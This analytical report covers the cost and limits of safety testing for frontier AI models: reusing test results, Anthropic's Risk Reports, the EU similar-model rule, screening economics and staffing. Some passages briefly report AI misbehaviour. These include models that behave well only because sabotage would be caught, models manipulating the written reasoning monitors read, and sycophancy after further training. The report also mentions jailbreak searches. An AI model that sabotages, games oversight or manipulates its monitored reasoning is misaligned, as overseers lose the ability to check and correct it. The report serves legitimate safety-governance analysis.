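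The claim about safeguards can fail even when the safeguards have not changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for eleven months during exchanges with contractors. Red-teaming results for those filters could not support any conclusion about those conversations.

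The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that B behaves no worse than A. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that further training can make a model behave worse without making it more capable. Anthropic wrote in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that its assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

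| Premise | Smaller copy | Further-trained version | Version with new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more capable | Usually true | Often false for the skills that the training targeted | True of the model, false of the product |
| Same safeguards | Outside filters carry over, but refusals may be weaker | Outside filters carry over, but classifiers that read the model's internals need retraining | Filters may not cover material that arrives through the tools |
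| Same uses | Mostly, though a lower price attracts more users | Usually true | False |
| Behaves no worse | Needs a check | Needs a check | Needs a check in the new setting |

The case for reusing test results is strongest when the new model is a smaller copy of one already tested. The developer can usually carry over the results of the long capability tests and repeat only the cheap tests of refusals and behaviour. It cannot skip those, because models in the same family can differ widely, as the GPT-6 models did in their resistance to biology attacks.

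The case for carrying over test results is weakest when the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, because the purpose of the training is to change the model. If the training was meant to improve programming, the developer should expect hacking ability to rise too, and can reasonably carry over only results on unrelated dangers, such as biology.

When a model gains new tools, the developer can keep earlier test results on what it knows, but not on what it can do. For example, a model that could only describe an attack in January may be able to carry it out in March if it can now run code.

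### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic reuses its analysis of risk more than it reuses test results. It still publishes a system card with each release, but since February 2026 it has assessed overall risk in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. Under its policy, Anthropic will probably analyse similar models together and must justify the grouping. It recommends the same approach for the whole industry, so that a developer could write one analysis for a broad category of models.

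The first two reports came out in late February and on 14 August, close to the six-month limit. Anthropic released at least five versions in between. The August report covered the company's models as of 15 July, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out nine days later and three weeks before the report. With a six-month interval, a model released just after one coverage date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report.

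Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026, in version 3.4 of the policy. Under version 3.0, a report had to cover every model that was public on the day the report was published, so it had to be rewritten at short notice whenever a model release came close to publication. The new rule allows a gap of up to 30 days between the coverage date and publication.

Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. This can take a lot of work. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, about six weeks after the first Risk Report. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model has 58 pages before its appendix and covers only the risk that the model acts harmfully on its own.

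Anthropic has also changed which models it compares a new one with. Under version 3.0, it used the models in the latest Risk Report. It now uses every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card. Suppose a June model is far ahead of everything in the February report, and a July model is about as capable as the June one. Both needed a separate discussion under the old wording, but only the June model does now.

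The change removes duplicate work, but it allows gains to build up unnoticed. If each of four releases is slightly better than the one before, none may count as significantly more capable, even if the fourth is well ahead of the first. The regular Risk Reports limit this buildup to about half a year.

Anthropic reserves some tests and reports for stronger models. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2026) promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's abilities. It can also leave out uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier. In June 2026, it covered two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in a single system card because they share an underlying model. But it has not used such reasoning to skip a system card for a major release, not even for Opus 5.

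### The European rule on similar models

The most detailed public rule on reusing test results is in the European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer skip some work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

A reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must have sent its report to the EU's AI Office. Models that were on the market before the chapter came out in 2025 can also be reference models. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

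The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light benchmarks of both general ability and the specific danger. The developer can disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

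The developer also has to leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

The main benefit of carrying results over is an exemption from independent outside evaluation. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most such evaluations, which is half of an eight-week release interval. Outside evaluation also depends more on other people's schedules than any other part of a testing round, so the exemption probably saves more time than money.

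A developer might apply these conditions to Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, with Mythos 5 as the reference. Their scores on Anthropic's general capability index were too close to tell apart, but Mythos 5.1 scored higher on the Firefox test by more than chance would explain. Mythos 5.1 would therefore probably fail the comparison for cyberattacks, though it might pass for biological weapons. The rule applies to each risk separately, so the developer could skip outside tests for one risk while arranging them for another.

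The result also depends on which model the new one is compared with. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, for example, Mythos 5.1 compared well with Mythos 5 but not with Opus 5. A developer seeking an exemption would naturally choose the reference model that makes its new model look better.

Saturated tests make the comparison unreliable. If the reference model and the new model both score 98%, the developer can truthfully report no increase, even if the new model is much more capable. Imprecise tests cause a similar problem, because the new score is more likely to fall within a wide error range. The required safety margin should correct for this, but the developer decides how wide to make the margin.

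The code deals better with small gains that accumulate. A reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, so a model that was excused from part of it should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one. Each new version then has to be compared with a fully assessed model.

If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. A developer that releases a version every eight weeks could release three more before the deadline, and if they all relied on that reference, it would have to do the same for each of them.

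### A quick screen before a full test

The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer chooses, such as a date or an amount of training computation. Bad results can lead to a full assessment. This is two-stage testing, in which every version gets a cheap screen and only those that look more dangerous get the full test. The expected cost per version is:

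*c* + *pF*

Two-stage testing is cheaper than testing every version in full if *p* is less than 1 − *c*/*F*, where *c* is the cost of the screen, *p* is the share of versions it flags, and *F* is the cost of the full test.

Suppose a screen costs $20,000, a full test costs $400,000, and the screen flags a third of versions for the full test. The expected cost is about $153,000 per version, about $247,000 less than running the full test on every version. Two-stage testing would still be cheaper if the screen flagged 94% of versions. If the screen takes two business days and the full test takes 20, the average delay falls from 20 days to just under nine, although a flagged version takes 22 and the developer cannot know in advance which versions will be flagged.

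That sum makes almost any screen look worthwhile because it leaves out the dangerous models that a screen misses. Including them gives:

*c* + *pF* + *qmL*

The new term multiplies the share of versions that are dangerous (*q*), the share of those that the screen misses (*m*), and the expected harm from releasing one (*L*).

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a dangerous model that testing missed had one chance in 1,000 of causing $200 billion in damage, *L* would be $200 million. The table compares three approaches using this hypothetical value of *L*, and also assumes that one version in 50 is dangerous and that a full test catches every dangerous version.

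| Approach | Testing | Expected harm from missed models | Total per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every version | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Screen that flags a third and misses 10% of dangerous versions | $153,000 | $400,000 | $553,000 |
| Screen that flags half and misses 2% of dangerous versions | $220,000 | $80,000 | $300,000 |

Of the three screens, the one with the lowest testing cost is the worst choice overall. The best is a more cautious screen that sends more harmless versions to the full test.

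The developer pays for the testing, but other people would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counted only its own spending would choose the screen that flags a third, which is a good reason for someone else to have a say in setting the threshold.

A developer would also struggle to measure its screen's miss rate. If it releases nine versions a year and the screen passes six, full tests on all six would almost never find a dangerous one, so it would take decades to tell a rate of 2% from one of 10%. A better method is to run the screen on older models that have already had full tests and count how often the results disagree, though this works only if new models are dangerous in the same ways as old ones.

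If the developer compares each version with the last one released, instead of the last one fully tested, a missed model becomes the standard for later ones, and every successor about as capable as it will pass too.

### Sharing results between organisations

Developers could also reuse each other's work. Those that sign the code recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. If five companies would each spend $300,000 to build the same test, they could instead build it once and pay $60,000 each.

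Shared records of results save less but are easier to set up. Every Eval Ever, for example, is a public project that collects evaluation results from many sources in a common format. A tester could look up scores for older or rival models in such a record instead of paying to test those models again. The saving matters most to small organisations, which can struggle to afford even one run of an expensive agent benchmark.

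A shared record of test results could help some developers show that a model needs fewer precautions. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. A developer could support its case for an exemption by comparing its model's scores with published scores for the downloadable model on the same tests.

But a record cannot contain results for a model that nobody outside the company has seen, so the developer still has to test each new frontier model itself. Scores are comparable only if the testers used similar scaffolds, token limits and numbers of runs, so the record has to include those details. When a developer improves its test, the old scores lose much of their value, which is why Anthropic reran its improved automated attacker on three older models.

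The most valuable kind of sharing would be using a competitor's tested model as the safe reference, but secrecy rules this out. The code allows it only if the developer has all the information it would need to assess that model in full, including its parameters, which no company gives a rival. Developers also have good reason to withhold the details of tests involving biological weapons or new software flaws, because the tasks could help an attacker.

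Contamination also limits sharing. Once many organisations have a set of test tasks, some of the tasks are likely to end up in training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks unaided but has seen the answers to a tenth of them. It will score about 64%. If that model is the reference, a new model that can solve 64% without having seen any answers will look no more capable, and the developer may skip a test that it needed. If only the new model has seen answers, it will look more capable than it is, and the developer may run a full test unnecessarily.

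The code partly addresses this by forbidding developers to train on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. A trusted body could do more by holding the tasks itself and running them for all developers. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models from several companies, and the European AI Office could take on a similar role if it had the staff.

### Whether reuse is worth the risk

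Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argues that safety commitments should reduce risk as much as possible for a given cost to the business. He thinks rules that require a lot of work for a modest benefit take safety staff away from more important problems and encourage people to satisfy the wording instead of the purpose. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was mainly defending its retreat from an implied promise to pause development, but his argument also applies to repeated testing.

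Anthropic's first safety policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and reported that the extra time had improved its elicitation of the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. A rushed test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability can be worse than an old result, because it gives new but false reassurance.

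Mowshowitz objects to the timing of the Risk Reports, writing that "3-6 months is a lot when model releases are every 2 months." He also calls the month-old coverage date in the August report "quite a while", but he accepts that the system cards and separate analyses fill much of the gap, which weakens his objection.

His stronger objection is that the best evidence for Claude Opus 4.6's safety was its inability to carry out serious sabotage without being caught. Such a model may behave well because misbehaviour would fail, so its good record is weak evidence about a successor that could get away with sabotage. Reusing misalignment results is therefore least reliable when the new model is more capable, and a developer has to show that the new model is still too weak for such sabotage before relying on the old one's behaviour.

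Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, are more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On balance, they prefer a policy that a company will follow to a stricter one that it will not. They also value the Risk Reports for covering internal models and explaining why Anthropic went ahead. They were particularly concerned that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and they also object that the company still relies largely on self-reporting. It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

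Self-reporting matters especially for reuse, because the developer decides whether a new model is "not significantly more capable" before the expensive tests, and that decision determines whether they happen. Karnofsky described heavy pressure under the old policy to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding would have been so costly for the company. He believes that Anthropic did not make unreasonable calls as a result. But a full test that would delay a launch by a month creates the same kind of pressure, on a smaller scale, with every release. If the developer published the scores, the reference model and the margin it allowed, an outside reviewer could check the comparison in a few days, at far less cost than repeating the tests.

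## Adding up a year of testing

A developer deciding how much testing to reuse needs to know what a year of testing costs. Adding up the prices of the separate jobs gives a rough budget.

### A budget for twelve releases

A developer's yearly cost is:

tests built or rebuilt + releases × (automated runs + expert hours + audit hours) + human trials

Suppose a frontier developer releases 12 versions a year and pays testers $150 an hour. Most of the prices below come from the real tests described in earlier sections. The quantities, the hourly rate and the price of computing are assumptions.

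| Item | Assumed quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Two biology benchmarks, thirty 40-hour tasks and one hacking test based on unpublished flaws, all replaced once a year | $5.2 million a year |
| Automated capability runs | 1,000 runs at $32 each on three snapshots | $0.1 million per version |
| Automated jailbreak search | 700,000 GPU-hours, as for GPT-5.6 | $1 million per search |
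| Expert hours | 3,000 for red-teaming, 500 for reading flagged answers, 500 for running and checking automated tests | $0.6 million per version |
| Alignment audit | 600 hours, plus a little computing | $0.1 million per version |
| Human uplift trial | One trial like Active Site's | $1.9 million per trial |

The developer could choose between three policies. Under full testing, it does everything in the table, including a trial, for every version. Under screening, it runs a $20,000 screen on all 12 versions, as in two-stage testing, and does everything in the table for the four that the screen flags. The other eight still get an audit, because the screen does not check behaviour.

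Under periodic studies, every version gets the automated capability runs, an audit and 74 hours of red-teaming, as much as Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1. Twice a year, the developer adds a long red-teaming campaign, a new jailbreak search and a human trial.

| Yearly cost in millions | Full testing | Screening | Periodic studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | $5.2 | $5.2 | $5.2 |
| Automated runs and searches | $13.2 | $4.6 | $3.2 |
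| Expert hours | $7.2 | $2.4 | $2.2 |
| Audits | $1.2 | $1.2 | $1.2 |
| Human trials | $22.8 | $7.6 | $3.8 |
| Total | $49.6 | $21.0 | $15.6 |
| Total per release | $4.1 | $1.8 | $1.3 |
| Full-time staff | 79 | 29 | 20 |

The staff numbers are based on an assumed 1,800 working hours a year and four people working for a year on each trial. They leave out the people who build the tests.

Human trials account for nearly half the cost of full testing. Running two a year instead of one per release cuts their annual cost from $22.8 million to $3.8 million, or about $317,000 per release, and the staff needed to run them from 48 people to eight. According to the METR post, organisers can now set up trials faster without losing rigour. Later trials may therefore need fewer staff than Active Site's.

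Periodic studies are also the cheapest policy if releases speed up. With 24 releases a year, their cost rises from $15.6 million to $19.2 million, while the cost of full testing rises to $94 million. The weakness of periodic studies is that ten of the 12 versions go on sale without a long red-teaming campaign of their own.

The ranking could change if automated runs become more expensive. If longer tasks raised their cost tenfold, to $1 million per version, periodic studies would cost $26.4 million. Screening would cost $24.6 million, or $26.8 million if the screen also became ten times as expensive.

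The cost of building tests could rise too. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If tests wear out twice as fast as a result, every policy would cost another $5.2 million a year.

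The budget leaves out monitoring during training, repairs to safeguards, and outside evaluators who work inside the company. Six such evaluators would add about $3 million a year under any of the policies.

### Overlapping test rounds

A developer also has to work out how many test rounds it will have open at once:

rounds open at once = length of a round ÷ release interval

If a round of testing takes four weeks and a new version comes out every two weeks, two rounds are always under way, so the developer needs two teams all year. The table shows what happens when either number changes.

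| Length of a round | Release every four weeks | Release every two weeks | Release every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Four weeks | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Eight weeks | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If a round of testing takes two weeks instead of four, the developer needs one team instead of two, and each model is ready two weeks sooner. If rounds still take four weeks but the release interval is halved, the developer needs four teams. The extra teams let the developer keep up with releases, but each model's results still take four weeks.

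A developer with a single team in the same situation could test only 13 of its 26 versions a year. It would have to skip the others, shorten the rounds or slow its releases.

If each round of testing takes four weeks, twelve releases a year, or one every 4.3 weeks, would keep one team busy more than 90% of the time. If one round overruns by a week, the next two start late. Releases also come unevenly (Anthropic's gaps in 2026 ranged from 39 to 69 days), so a developer with just enough staff on average will sometimes have too few.

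Long studies overlap most. If a developer ran an uplift trial for each of its 12 releases in a year, and each trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and four to analyse, it would have nearly three trials under way at once on average. If each trial also took a year to prepare, the developer would have more than 12 under way. METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic drew on data that the company supplied over about 11 weeks, longer than any gap between Anthropic's main releases this year.

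### Compared with training costs and revenue

Hugging Face says evaluation "still looks like a rounding error" for a frontier model that costs $50 million to $100 million to train. The budget above is roughly consistent with this. Testing one version in full costs $1.8 million without the trial, or 2% to 4% of that training cost, and $3.7 million with it, or 4% to 7%.

Testing's share of a model's cost should shrink as training gets more expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A $3.7 million test round would be less than 0.4% of that. However, many of the 12 versions would be existing models trained further, which cost much less to make than new ones, so testing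 could be a larger share of their cost.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, about the cost of testing one version in full without a trial.

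*Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, the company would take in the $49.6 million for a year of full testing in under seven hours.

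The cost of testing has also fallen sharply relative to spending on computing. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and now spends close to $40 billion a year. The full testing budget would have been 11% of the 2023 figure but is about 0.1% of the current one. Even if the true cost of testing is ten times higher, it would be only a little over 1% of Anthropic's current computing spending.

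The closest figure a large developer has disclosed covers all safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

The 6% figure covers a single week, leaves out salaries, and combines testing with other safety work, such as research on new methods. If a third of Anthropic's computing went to research and development, 6% of that third would be worth about $800 million a year. The $13.2 million for automated runs and searches under full testing would be less than 2% of that $800 million.

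Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public track how AI companies divide their computing. A separate figure for testing would be more useful here, though a company could improve its figure by running more tests without learning anything from them.

### Outside testers and small developers

Periodic studies of one developer would cost $15.6 million a year. That is a large sum for an outside tester like METR, slightly more than it thought it could use for all its work in 2026. METR's new funding commitments of about $71 million would pay for a year of such studies at four companies, with about $9 million left over.

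But METR could not staff the studies. They need 20 full-time people per company, and METR has about two dozen technical staff. With extra money, METR could buy computing right away, but hiring and training another 60 people would take much longer.

Academic groups reach their budget limits much sooner. Hugging Face calculates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000.

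For small models, testing can cost more than training. The nonprofit EleutherAI released its Pythia models with 154 saved checkpoints each, so that researchers could study how abilities develop during training. Researchers found that running a standard set of tests on all the checkpoints could cost more than the training itself. Evaluating one new design on The Well, a physics benchmark, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each.

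Neither example is a safety test, but small developers face the same problem because a test costs about the same to build no matter how little the model cost to train. A company with $20 million a year to spend would not have much left for making models after paying for periodic studies. It can avoid most of that cost if its models are well behind the frontier, because larger companies' results give it some idea of what models like its own can do. A small company that catches up with the frontier in one dangerous area, such as biology, cannot rely on those results.

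### What limits testing

Money cannot be the main limit for a company like Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand according to Mowshowitz. The main limit must be a shortage of specialists or calendar time, or an unwillingness to delay releases.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on the rising cost of AI, says the useful amount of computing for safety evaluations is probably growing faster than an organisation can sustainably increase its staff. He was replying to a reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* who asked whether running agents would take up a growing share of the cost of these evaluations.

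Ord found only weak evidence of a trend in METR's data, and he expected rising computing costs to affect tests of ever longer tasks more than other safety tests. He had no firm view on whether developers should run a few very expensive tests or many cheaper ones.

Suppose useful computing grows fourfold each year, as Anthropic's spending does now, while the number of testers grows by half each year. After two years, each tester would have about seven times as much computing to direct and output to check. More computing would then help only if testers could check the results faster.

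Large developers could afford to pay specialists more. Tripling the hourly rate to $450 would add about $17 million to the cost of full testing, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's revenue. But higher pay would not end the shortage soon, because it would not quickly produce more people who can judge a plan for a biological weapon. It would also draw staff away from outside testers.

Calendar time limits only some of the jobs. It matters most for human trials and least for automated searches. A four-week round of testing can delay a release by less than four weeks if some of the work starts before training ends.

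Any delay that remains is probably the most expensive part of testing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $183 million a day. If a new model raises revenue by 1%, a four-week delay costs about $51 million, slightly more than a year of full testing. Delaying all 12 releases by four weeks would cost over $600 million. The 1% is an assumption. A delay also costs nothing extra if the company needs the time for other launch work anyway.

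So a developer has little financial reason to economise on tests that run alongside its other work, but a strong one to resist tests that hold up a release. This fits the complaints from outside testers, who have mostly objected to short testing periods rather than low fees. It also suggests that testing at the largest companies is limited mainly by how long they are willing to delay a release, because delay is so expensive.

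Some insiders doubt that companies will pay this cost. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders told Axios that the race between companies and countries may be incompatible with safety. Two months later, in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), employees who know about the strongest unreleased models said they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people but named none of them.

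The companies' replies in the November article suggest otherwise. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and had delayed the main training of a recent model to allow more time for security. These are the companies' own statements, but Anthropic was describing a delay that had already happened.

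Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues that Anthropic's filing plays down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. He expects Anthropic to bring in embedded evaluators on its own but to slow development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic had a reason to sound cautious about costs, because investors read stock market filings. His claim about slowing development is consistent with the cost of delay, since much of the revenue that a company loses by waiting goes to competitors. Waiting would be cheaper if they all did it, so a rule that applied to every developer could achieve more than a larger testing budget at one of them.

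Another explanation is that the tests themselves are becoming less informative. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by confidence in monitoring, because models can manipulate the written reasoning that developers use to check their behaviour. If he is right, a company could pay for every test in the budget and still not know whether a model is safe. The sources in the November Axios article similarly said that researchers had not found technical solutions for controlling the most advanced models.

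A company may delay a release because its tests are unfinished or because testers have found a problem that nobody can fix. More testers would shorten only the first kind of delay.

Pachocki also wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors and government bodies. Delaying a release would then no longer depend on a company's willingness, but the shortage of specialists would get worse, because auditors and regulators would need the same people that developers and METR already compete for.

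### If AI agents do most of the work

AI agents could ease the shortage of specialists. According to Kahn, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Neither company gives a separate figure for safety testing.

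If agents did 80% of the expert and audit hours in the budget, full testing would take about 11,000 human hours a year instead of 55,200, which is work for six people instead of 31. If people still had to do a fifth of each round, the same staff could handle at most five times as many rounds.

The saving in money is harder to estimate. If $600 of computing bought 3.1 workdays of agent effort, an agent workday would cost about $190, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a human tester's time. The total cost of full testing would fall by about $5.6 million, to $44 million. But the $600 is a median and the 3.1 is an average across the organisation, so heavy users probably make the real price per workday much higher. At five times $190 a workday, agents would save only about $1.3 million.

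People would still have to do much of the difficult work. More than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents, like AI auditors, may also have the same flaws they are looking for.

With more agent labour, computing could become the limit. Tadepalli explains the general relationship in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), which uses a model of research in which progress is proportional to:

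labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

Nobody has estimated these exponents for safety testing, but the same reasoning probably applies, because an agent that designs a test still needs computing to run it. If labour grew tenfold and computing stayed the same, output would rise only about 3.5-fold, compared with tenfold if both grew tenfold.

A large developer could afford ten times the computing in the periodic studies budget, which would cost $32 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's current spending on computing. But the developer would have to take the chips from other work, and it may have few to spare just before a launch.

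*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra computing for safety research either from its customers or from the research that makes its AI more capable. In the model, taking it from customers does not change when new abilities arrive, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety work more time.

In one simulation, Gan assumed a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety early in the period cut this to 14%, within one percentage point of the result for the best tested policy that also slowed research. The size of the effect depends on how quickly safety research is assumed to reduce risk, and testing may reduce it differently. But the result suggests that a company could do much more safety work without first agreeing to slow its research.

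Agents would change human trials least. They could help recruit volunteers, answer questions and analyse results, but the volunteers would still need eight weeks in a laboratory to show what they can do. If agents did most of the other work and the developer still ran a trial for every release, trials would make up more than half of its testing budget and take longer than any other job.
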